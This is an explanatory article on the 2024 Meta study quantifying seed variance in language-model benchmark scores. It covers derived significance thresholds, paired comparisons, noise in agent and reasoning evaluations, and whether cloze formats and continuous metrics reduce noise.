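# Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks: the 2024 Meta study of noise in language-model scores

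## What did the study measure, and how much did scores vary?

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured how much the test scores of large language models vary by chance alone. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers judge these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with an automatic way of marking each answer. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. On a multiple-choice item, the evaluator usually computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer. On an open task, the model writes a solution, and a script compares the result with the correct one or runs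 the code. The score is normally the percentage of items the model gets right.

Developers use these scores to rank finished models, which is why nearly every release comes with a list of benchmark results. They also use them earlier, to decide how to train a model. When a developer has two candidate collections of training text, training a full-size model on each is too expensive. Developers therefore usually train a small model on each collection and choose the one whose model scores higher, as *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes. An experiment that changes one such choice and holds everything else fixed is called a pretraining ablation. Its result is reliable only if the difference in scores came from the changed choice and not from luck.

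### Why identical set-ups give different scores

Training a language model is partly random. A model consists of millions or billions of adjustable values called weights, which the training program sets at random before the first step. The program then shows the model text in shuffled order and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. A number called the training seed determines the starting weights and the order of the text, so runs with different seeds end with different weights, even with the same code, data and hardware.

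The resulting models tend to be about equally able but disagree on individual items. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs, ten seeds at each of five small model sizes. On two sets of science questions, models that differed only in seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from chance. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the total score, and the remainder is noise.

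Researchers had already warned against ignoring such noise. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 translation papers and found that most drew conclusions from score differences without testing for statistical significance. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a benchmark result is a single random sample from the scores a method could have produced. Neither paper gives language-model developers the size of the noise on a particular benchmark, which Madaan and colleagues set out to measure. The team of eight, from Meta, University College London, Stanford and the AI company Cohere, posted their paper in June 2024. They later presented it as a poster at a workshop on machine learning and regulation at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's main conferences.

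### Ten runs and what they cost

The study mainly used ten models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers trained each on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the same data mix, order and settings, varying only the starting weights. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, after every 10 billion tokens, which gave 21 checkpoints per model and 210 in all. They added 41 other Meta models and checkpoints of the Llama type and 32 publicly available models, from Qwen 1.5 with half a billion weights to DeepSeek V2 with 236 billion, for a total of 283. Only the 210 checkpoints were used to estimate how much scores vary with the starting weights. The other models were used mostly in the paper's later experiments on selecting better questions.

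All the models faced 13 established benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming.

Training the ten models took about 153,000 GPU-hours, based on figures in the paper's appendix. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or just under 60 hours, on 256 Nvidia A100 processors, which is about 15,300 GPU-hours. Scoring the 210 checkpoints took roughly another 5,900 GPU-hours, since one pass through the 13 benchmarks took eight GPUs three and a half hours on average. A developer who only wanted a trained model would have needed just one run, so the other nine, which used 90% of the training compute, served only to measure the noise.

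This is why such measurements are still rare. Van der Wal and colleagues went no further than models with 410 million weights because they lacked computing power. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, trained five seeds on each of two data sets, but only at its smallest model size, and called this common practice. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs in its main experiments because of cost, with three seeds for only one set-up at 3 billion weights. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion weights each to study the effects of seeds and data order, but judged that kind of noise too expensive to measure for large models, citing the Meta study as an example.

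### Three measures

*Seed variance* is the study's central quantity. At each checkpoint the authors took the ten scores on a benchmark, one from each run, and computed their standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values typically lie from their average. They then averaged the 21 standard deviations:

$$\text{seed variance} = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{t=1}^{21} \text{SD}(\text{ten scores at checkpoint } t)$$

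Suppose three runs score 40, 41 and 42 at the first checkpoint and 43, 43.5 and 44 at the second. The standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.5, and the seed variance is their average, 0.75 points. The name is misleading, because in statistics a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Readers who mistake the published figures for true variances and take their square roots will get the wrong answer.

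The *95% interval* concerns a different source of chance. It takes one model as given and allows for the limited number of items. A benchmark of 100 questions is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another 100 of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. For a score S, written as a fraction, on N right-or-wrong items, the margin on either side is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

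The square root is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean cover 95% of a bell curve. COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, has 100 items, and the ten models averaged 78.8% on it at the end of training. The formula gives 1.96 × √(0.788 × 0.212 / 100) = 0.080, or 8 percentage points up or down. Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks also computes the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of the benchmark's items, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies. With enough samples, the two methods agreed.

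Someone with a single model can compute only the confidence interval. Measuring seed variance requires several training runs, but it is useful for pretraining ablations because it shows how much a score might change if the developer trained the same model again with a different random seed.

*Monotonicity* describes how steadily a score moves in one direction during training. The study measures it with the Kendall rank correlation between a run's successive scores and a list that only rises. The calculation compares every pair of checkpoints. It is the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher, minus the number in which it scores lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If four checkpoints score 30, 32, 31 and 35, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so the result is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means that the score never falls, and a value near 0 means that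 later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones about half the time.

### The estimates

The table gives nine of the 13 benchmarks, smallest first. The mean is the ten models' average score at the end of training, in percent. Seed variance and the 95% interval are in percentage points and averaged over all of training, so the interval differs slightly from what the formula gives for the final mean.

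| Benchmark | What the items ask | Items | Chance level | Mean | Seed variance | 95% interval (±) | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | pick the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 50 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 0.56 |
| HumanEval | write a short program | 164 | 0 | 11.89 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 0.79 |
| ARC-C | school science, multiple choice | 1,165 | 25 | 39.71 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 0.88 |
| GSM8k | school mathematics in words | 1,319 | 0 | 4.10 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
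| AGIEval | questions from human exams | 2,546 | 20 | 23.44 | 0.77 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions, open answer | 3,610 | 0 | 16.43 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | pick the sensible continuation | 10,042 | 25 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | trivia, open answer | 11,313 | 0 | 42.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, multiple choice | 14,042 | 25 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

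Small benchmarks are noisy because each question makes up a larger share of the score. One COPA question is worth a full point, so a seed variance of 2.15 points amounts to about two questions. On HumanEval, 1.11 points is fewer than two programming problems. HellaSwag's 0.21 points is about 21 questions out of 10,000, which is roughly ten times as many as on COPA but a much smaller share of the total.

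Size only roughly predicts seed variance, though. GSM8k has about a third as many items as Natural Questions but a lower seed variance, because the models could solve almost none of its problems, and scores that are all close to zero have little room to differ. Relative to its mean score, GSM8k is among the noisiest of the nine benchmarks, with a seed variance equal to a tenth of the mean, compared with 0.3% for HellaSwag. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 6,511 difficult reasoning problems, has a seed variance of 0.87, which is higher than that of ARC-C, even though ARC-C has fewer than a fifth as many items.

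After training on 210 billion tokens, the models answered 25.86% of questions correctly on MMLU, the largest benchmark in the study, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Their scores fluctuated during training instead of rising. MMLU's monotonicity of 0.09 means that the later of two checkpoints scored higher in only about 55% of pairs, compared with more than 99% on HellaSwag. The seed variance of 0.57 points therefore describes models that had not yet learned the task in this format (a reworded version of the same questions gave steadier results), and it would be a mistake to apply it to models that can do MMLU. AGIEval, with a mean a few points above chance, has the second-lowest monotonicity of the 13 benchmarks. The models were well above chance on COPA, and its modest monotonicity of 0.56 is probably due in large part to the coarse scale of 100 items.

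Madaan and colleagues observe that seed variance is generally well below the 95% interval. This is true of the published figures, but they report seed variation as one standard deviation and the interval as 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the interval by 1.96 makes the two comparable. Item uncertainty is still larger than seed variation on COPA (4.2 points against 2.15) and HellaSwag (0.47 against 0.21). But seed variation is larger on five of the 13 benchmarks, namely MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (competition mathematics) and, by margins that could be due to chance, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. If each item flipped between right and wrong independently between runs, seeds could not cause more spread than the standard error. Where they clearly do, as on BIG-Bench Hard (0.87 against 0.55), a change of starting weights must push many items in the same direction at once.

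### Limits of the design

Averaging over 21 checkpoints makes the estimate steadier but mixes the start of training with the end. At the final checkpoint alone, the standard deviation was 1.75 points on HumanEval, well above the 1.11 in the table, and 0.12 on HellaSwag instead of 0.21. A developer comparing finished runs needs the final figure. "Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks" reports that the variation stays fairly constant as scores rise, and suggests that its estimates may therefore hold for longer training. The HumanEval gap fits poorly with that observation, but ten runs are too few to settle the matter. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.75 from ten values is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.2.

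Ten runs can also miss rare training failures. Two of the ten largest models studied by van der Wal and colleagues had sudden jumps in training error and ended up as outliers in accuracy. Including such a run in a sample of ten makes a large difference to the standard deviation.

All ten models in the Meta study have the same size and architecture, and their training was short. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gives 7 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens as an example of large-scale training, which is almost fifty times as much text as the Meta models were trained on. His own seed experiment used smaller models, with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Across eight seeds, he found accuracy gaps of 2–4% between the best and worst runs, with HellaSwag again relatively stable. For eight runs, that gap is typically just under three standard deviations, so his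 figures suggest standard deviations of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points, the same order as the Meta estimates for ARC-C or HumanEval. This gives some reassurance about smaller models but leaves open what happens in much larger or longer runs. Outsiders cannot extend the Meta analysis because, as van der Wal and colleagues note, the checkpoints are not public.

The study varied only the starting weights. The paper describes identical data loading and a deterministic data order, but a later passage on smaller benchmarks attributes the noise to the seed for "initialisation and data ordering". The later phrase is most likely a slip, since the description of the design is explicit and appears more than once, so the estimates leave out any variance that reshuffling the training text would add.

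How much variation reshuffling the training data would add is uncertain, but the evidence suggests fairly little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a direct comparison using groups of five small models. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent and their variances added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. These figures are rough because each group had only five models, and they measure loss in models of 300 million weights, not benchmark scores at 7 billion. At a reviewer's request, Allen-Zhu tested benchmark accuracy with the data order fixed and found that changing only the starting weights still produced substantial variation. The Meta figures are therefore probably a slight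 underestimate for a developer whose ablations also reshuffle the data.

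## How large must a score difference be before it means something?

Suppose two models trained on different training sets score 70% and 71% on HellaSwag. Seed variance helps a developer judge whether the second training set is the better choice, so that it would win again if both models were retrained from new starting weights and tested on the same items. The 95% interval helps the developer judge whether the finished model with 71% is better at this kind of task, so that it would also win on another 10,000 similar items.

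### Thresholds for two single runs

Both scores contain error, so the difference between them is noisier than either score. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of one score. Chance alone pushes the difference past 1.96 of these standard deviations, in either direction, one time in twenty. The threshold is therefore 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, times the standard deviation of one score. If a 95% interval is reported instead, its half-width already includes the factor 1.96, so the threshold is √2 times the half-width.

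$$\text{seed threshold} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{seed variance}$$

$$\text{item threshold} = \sqrt{2} \times \text{95\% interval}$$

These thresholds do not appear in Madaan and colleagues' paper but follow from its published figures. Values below are in percentage points, and the standard error is the 95% interval divided by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Seed variance | Standard error | Seed threshold | Item threshold |
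|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2.15 | 4.23 | 5.96 | 11.74 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.08 | 5.63 |
| ARC-C | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.22 | 3.87 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.87 | 0.55 | 2.41 | 1.51 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| MATH | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The extra point on HellaSwag exceeds the seed threshold but not the item threshold. The second collection of text probably did help on these items, but the two intervals don't show whether the model trained on it would also score higher on new ones.

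In the last five rows, the seed threshold is higher than the item threshold, so a developer who used only the item threshold would too often mistake noise for a real difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than the item threshold about 22% of the time, instead of 5%.

Training more models per option lowers the seed threshold. With n runs of each option, the threshold is 1.96 × seed variance × √(2/n), so five runs per option lower it from 2.22 points to 0.99 on ARC-C and from 0.58 to 0.26 on HellaSwag. Adding runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items, because every run is scored on the same ones.

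A real difference equal to the threshold still goes undetected half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain on ARC-C, a developer would need about ten training runs for each of the two options, twice the total in the Meta study.

The seed threshold can be too low in practice for three reasons. First, the published seed variance is an average over training. Using the standard deviation at the final checkpoint instead raises the HumanEval threshold from 3.1 to 4.9 points. Second, an estimate of the spread from only three runs per option is unreliable, so the multiplier should be 2.78 rather than 1.96. Third, a developer who compares identical recipes on 13 independent benchmarks has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

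### The objection from data noise

The seed threshold keeps the items fixed, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to that. Wang, who also works at Meta, splits the variance of a model's marks into two parts:

$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here A is the mark on an item (1 or 0), x is the item, and ε is the random seed. The first term on the right is the data variance, which arises because some items are harder than others. The second is the prediction variance, which arises because the same model can answer the same item differently on another attempt. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the rest has a data variance of 0.25 and no prediction variance. A model that solves every item half the time has a prediction variance of 0.25 and no data variance.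 Both score about 50%, and the usual formula gives them the same 95% interval.

Wang counts training seeds as a source of prediction noise, so changing the seed while keeping the same questions cannot measure data noise. In his example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. The second model would lead by two questions in every run. But drawing a different 100 questions typically changes a score by about five, so the lead is no evidence that the second model is better.

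Madaan and colleagues could reply that they recommend seed variance for a narrower purpose. They describe it as closer to what a developer needs when comparing two data mixes, which is the question about the training choice. Wang accepts that prediction noise is enough when only the specific items matter, but his examples are unusual, such as a driving test with published questions. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the fixed benchmark a larger role, treating it as the right target whenever the aim is to compare two models on the same problems. For Ye, the wider population matters when the problems stand in for tasks in general. The choice greatly affects the margin of error. Ye cites a finding on repeated runs of coding problems that the usual pooled interval was about twice as wide as it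 should be for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should be for new problems.

A pretraining ablation falls between these cases because the developer tests on fixed items but wants a data mix that will also help elsewhere. The score difference must therefore exceed the seed threshold, but that alone is not enough to show that the mix will help beyond those items.

### Comparing models item by item

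The item threshold in the table treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answer the same items, and an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to use this, the paired comparison. The evaluator subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item and computes the standard error of these differences. The result depends on the correlation r between the two models' marks:

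$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If both models have the same standard error and r is 0.5, the paired standard error equals that of a single model. The threshold then falls from √2 times the 95% interval to the interval itself. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found roughly this level of noise on most benchmarks. His explanation is that two equally good models have about the same chance of success on each item, and that prediction variance makes up half of each model's total variance. Pairing cancels the other half, the data variance, because the models share it. The two remaining prediction variances add up to one model's total variance.

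The published 95% intervals can therefore serve as rough thresholds for paired comparisons, such as 0.93 points on HellaSwag and 8.3 on COPA. A one-point difference on HellaSwag now exceeds its threshold. These thresholds do not work when models score near chance on a multiple-choice test, as they do on MMLU in this study, because the models' guesses have little in common.

When each item is marked right or wrong, only the items on which two models disagree affect the score difference. If model A alone is right on *a* items and model B alone is right on *b* items, the score difference, measured in standard errors, is approximately (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*). Suppose A leads by ten problems on HumanEval, or 6 points. If the models disagree on 30 problems, 20 to 10, the result is 1.8, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If they disagree on only 14, 12 to 2, it is 2.7, and the same lead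 is significant. Total scores alone don't show which case applies, so evaluators should publish results for each item.

Pairing removes much of the data noise, and averaging many answers to each item removes prediction noise. For two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and together they lower it to between 2 and 4. With enough answers per item, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A large difference can also matter less than it seems, because a model that is right 60% of the time on every item and one that is right 90% of the time can both reach 100% by majority vote over many answers.

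Published intervals often answer neither question well. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of around 7 points either way on HumanEval. By that method, two models must differ by about 10 points for the difference to mean something, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons fall short. Miller finds that the same report's intervals are probably too narrow on reading tests, where several questions share a passage and are not independent. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP. According to Wang, the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on fewer than 100 command-line tasks, mistakenly include only prediction noise and leave out the noise from the choice of tasks.

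Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard confidence intervals understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. The item thresholds for COPA and HumanEval are therefore probably too low. In Miller's example, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

### Why the two kinds of noise cannot simply be added

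A developer may want to know whether a data mix would help again with new seeds and new items. Adding the squares of seed variance and the standard error is the wrong way to combine these two sources of noise, as an appendix to Wang's paper explains. A training seed changes the whole model, so it can shift the scores on many items in the same direction, whereas chance acts on each item separately when a model samples a fresh answer to each one.

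Seed variance includes separate flips on individual items and a shift shared across items. A single model's standard error already includes the flips, so adding seed variance to it counts them twice. Using the standard error alone leaves out the shared shift. The correct figure is at least the larger of the standard error and the seed standard deviation, and at most the square root of the sum of their squares. For a single run this range is narrow, from 0.47 to 0.52 points on HellaSwag and from 0.87 to 1.03 on BIG-Bench Hard.

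Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a clear example of a shared shift. They fine-tuned one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed, which set both the new weights and the data order. On 1,000 items the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The highest and lowest scores differed by 7.7 points, more than twice the 3.4-point margin they expected from the choice of items. The weakest run omitted the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. It also did much worse on logic questions.

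Wang looked for the same effect by applying the paired test to models that differed only in training seed. If changing the seed only flipped answers independently of one another, about 5% of model pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than that on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag. The table of thresholds shows the same contrast between the two benchmarks.

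Wang concludes that developers should not simply adopt variation between training seeds as their standard of significance. But his result for Natural Questions also shows that the paired test does not identify the cause of a difference. When the test finds a difference between two seeds, one model may really be better at such questions, but only because of luck in the starting weights. The cause doesn't matter to a developer choosing which finished model to release, but a developer choosing a data mix needs to know whether the mix produced the difference. That requires several seeds or a good estimate of how much scores vary between them.

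### A cheaper estimate from a single run

Heineman and colleagues tested whether the last checkpoints of one run could provide that estimate. They used ten small models that differed only in starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. For each benchmark, they compared the spread in scores between runs with the variation among a single run's final checkpoints. The two were closely related across benchmarks, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Measuring the variation within a run requires more evaluations but no extra training.

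In a separate check on a model with 7 billion weights, 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate this variation to within 20% on most benchmarks. This somewhat overstates the accuracy, because the researchers drew the 20 from the same 30 checkpoints whose variation they treated as the true value.

The correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but variation within a run and variation between seeds may still differ in size, so a developer cannot put the first straight into the formula for the seed threshold. The checkpoints of one healthy run also cannot show that another seed would have gone wrong, as in the Greek experiment. Wang points out that they leave out data noise too. On the other hand, Heineman and colleagues found benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the uncertainty from items is low but scores vary a lot between checkpoints. An interval based on items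 alone would miss that variation.

### Models that sample their answers

Reasoning models and agents usually choose each token partly at random, so one trained model can get different scores on the same benchmark. A sampling seed fixes these random choices. Unlike a new training seed, a new sampling seed requires only another evaluation.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models with 20 sampling seeds each on tests including AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems worth 3.3 points each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure is probably the range from lowest to highest score, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. A range of 15 points over 20 runs suggests a standard deviation of about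 4, and so a threshold of about 11 points for comparing two single runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would lower that threshold to about 3.5 points. When they retested several small models trained with reinforcement learning, the gains over the starting model were within the variation across that model's repeated runs.

Averaging over repeated runs cannot make up for having only 30 problems. Under the assumptions of one of Miller's examples, even with unlimited runs, a 30-item test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 17 points. Making the model less random doesn't solve this either, because Miller shows that always taking the most probable answer can turn prediction noise that averaging would remove into data noise that remains.

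Agents take many steps, so a small early difference can change the rest of a run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two sets of agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each of 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, because small differences in computation still led to different tokens.

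Wang's model of noise predicts almost the same figure. For an agent that solves 35% of 500 tasks, it gives a standard deviation of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. Two single runs would then need to differ by about 4 points for the difference to mean something. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks and don't account for data noise.

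The noise is similar in size on the more recent *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make software run faster. Scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three runs. The leading agent scored between 32.7 and 40.2 but came first every time. Total scores from three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, since the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one. Wang recommends calculating the noise from the results on each item instead. In his simulation with 100 items and five runs, this made the variance of the noise estimate about 500 times smaller.

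His method assumes that chance affects each item independently, which may not always hold for agents. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found more variation than simple random sampling predicts on both a mathematics test and an agent benchmark, although the rankings barely changed.

Repeated sampling also doesn't measure training noise. Ten evaluations of one model trained with reinforcement learning can show that this model beats its starting point, but the training itself must be repeated to test whether the method would produce an improvement again.

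## Do continuous metrics and the cloze format reduce the noise?

Madaan and colleagues recommend two ways to reduce noise in pretraining ablations that take less compute than extra training runs. Both change only how the evaluator poses or scores the same items. The cloze format turns a multiple-choice question into text for the model to complete. A continuous metric uses the probabilities the model assigns to answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

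### One question in two formats

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post about conflicting MMLU scores, gives an example from the benchmark that begins "Glucose is transported into the muscle cell:". In the standard format, the prompt contains this line, four lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator computes the probability of each option's full text as a continuation.

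The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which becomes tiny as the text gets longer. Evaluators therefore use the negative log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of those probabilities and reverses the sign. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so a lower total means a more probable text. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a model early in training.

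| Option | Probability of the letter (standard) | Negative log-likelihood of the text (cloze) | The same, per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 (correct) | 0.23 | 11.1 | 0.30 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.31 | 12.4 | 0.40 |
| C. via hexokinase | 0.24 | 8.4 | 0.60 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.22 | 18.0 | 0.50 |

In the standard format this model answers B, perhaps only because it favours that letter. In the cloze format C has the lowest total negative log-likelihood, mainly because it is so short, and dividing by length gives the correct answer, A. Madaan and colleagues describe choosing the option with the lowest negative log-likelihood. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, divides by the number of characters for MMLU. For ARC-C, where correct answers often contain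 unusual words, it compares each answer's probability with and without the question. Cloze scores are comparable only if the evaluators handled length in the same way.

### When the cloze format helps and when it misleads

Switching MMLU to the cloze format raised the ten 7B models' average score at the end of training from 25.86% to 37.47% and reduced seed variance from 0.57 to 0.22 points. Monotonicity, which measures how steadily the score rises during training, went from 0.09 to 0.95. The seed threshold for comparing two single runs fell from 1.58 points to 0.61. The 95% interval grew slightly, from 0.72 to 0.79, because the uncertainty from a limited number of items is greatest for scores near 50%. The cloze format therefore made the training signal clearer but did not make the benchmark a better sample of possible questions.

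The likely reason is that matching an answer to its letter in a list is a separate skill, which a model may learn only after it can recognize a plausible continuation. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13B model for longer, its standard score jumped at about 800 billion tokens and then stayed above its cloze score. Gu and colleagues found the same crossover at about 400 billion tokens in a 7B model, OLMo-7B-0424, so there is no fixed token count at which to switch formats. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective on a competition to design evaluations for early training, describes the early part of this pattern in models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. During their first 200 billion tokens, standard MMLU gave mostly random results for the smaller models, while a cloze version gave informative learning curves.

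After the crossover, the cloze format understates what a model can do. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on standard MMLU and 60.6% on the cloze version. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 finished models without solved examples in the prompt and reported averages of 63.6% on the standard version and 40.1% on the cloze version. Many questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make little sense without their options, and an answer like "none of the above" has no meaning as a continuation. On HellaSwag, whose options are already continuations, the models scored higher in the cloze format (70.8%) than with letters (34.4%).

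The format can also change which model scores higher. Hugging Face tried a hybrid version of MMLU that showed the options but scored the letter and text of each answer together. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B on this version, 52.7% to 48.8%, but LLaMA-65B led 63.6% to 55.8% when the evaluator compared only the letters.

Madaan and colleagues defend the cloze format as a predictor of later standard-format scores, citing a correlation of 0.92 between the two across 70 models. This suggests that cloze scores put models in roughly the right order, but the models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. If their standard-format scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from the cloze score would still typically miss by about 6 points. A pretraining ablation often depends on a difference of one or two points, and the correlation is little evidence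 that cloze scores can predict differences that small.

A developer can run both formats on the same checkpoint to find out which to use. While the standard score is close to 25%, only the cloze score is informative. Gu and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the higher score, which is sensible for a table of finished models. In an ablation this can mislead, because if only one of two models has passed the crossover, the developer ends up comparing scores from two different tests. A data mix with many exam-style questions can also make the crossover happen earlier. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models of that name, gives a related reason for keeping such material out of the main stage of pretraining, namely that it has an outsized effect on benchmark results and can confound comparisons of other data sources.

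### Probabilities instead of marks

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.28 but another option stays ahead, a continuous metric reflects the progress and accuracy doesn't. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Madaan and colleagues used the probability of an answer, averaged over items. For open tasks such as GSM8k and HumanEval, they used the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer.

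The paper is inconsistent about which probability it used on multiple-choice items. The text and appendix refer to the "predicted" answer, but a figure caption refers to the "correct" one. The correct answer is more likely, because the reported MMLU average is 0.2511. A model that is guessing usually gives some letters a higher probability than others, so the probability of its predicted answer would average well above 0.25.

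To compare the two kinds of metric, the study divides the mean score of the ten finished models by their standard deviation and calls the result the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation across seeds}}$$

This ratio was higher for the continuous metric on every benchmark tested, often several times higher. But a high ratio doesn't always indicate a strong signal. On standard MMLU, it was 52 for accuracy and 348 for probability, although the models were guessing and there was almost no signal. The ratio is inflated because its numerator includes the 25 points a model gets by guessing. Converting a thermometer's readings from Celsius to kelvin similarly raises the mean divided by the standard deviation without making the thermometer more precise.

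Subtracting the chance level from the mean removes this flaw. The last two columns below are not in the paper. They are calculated from its published means and ratios, assuming that the option probabilities add up to 1 on each item, so that chance is 0.25 for the continuous metric too. The HellaSwag average of 0.2833 supports this assumption, since the raw probability of a whole sentence would be far smaller.

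| Benchmark | Published ratio, accuracy | Published ratio, continuous | Above chance, accuracy | Above chance, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, standard | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| ARC-C | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| GSM8k | 7.9 | 15.2 | 7.9 | no chance level |

The advantage of continuous metrics disappears on standard MMLU, reverses on HellaSwag and is much smaller on ARC-C. With only ten runs, two estimates of the same standard deviation can differ by a factor of nearly two by chance, so the HellaSwag and ARC-C results are weak evidence either way. The continuous metric has a clearer lead on COPA, at 46 against 14. The benefit of the cloze format is much more robust, since the format raises the corrected ratio for MMLU accuracy from 1.7 to 101.

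On GSM8k, the published ratio favours the worse of two models with the same standard deviation, because a lower negative log-likelihood is better.

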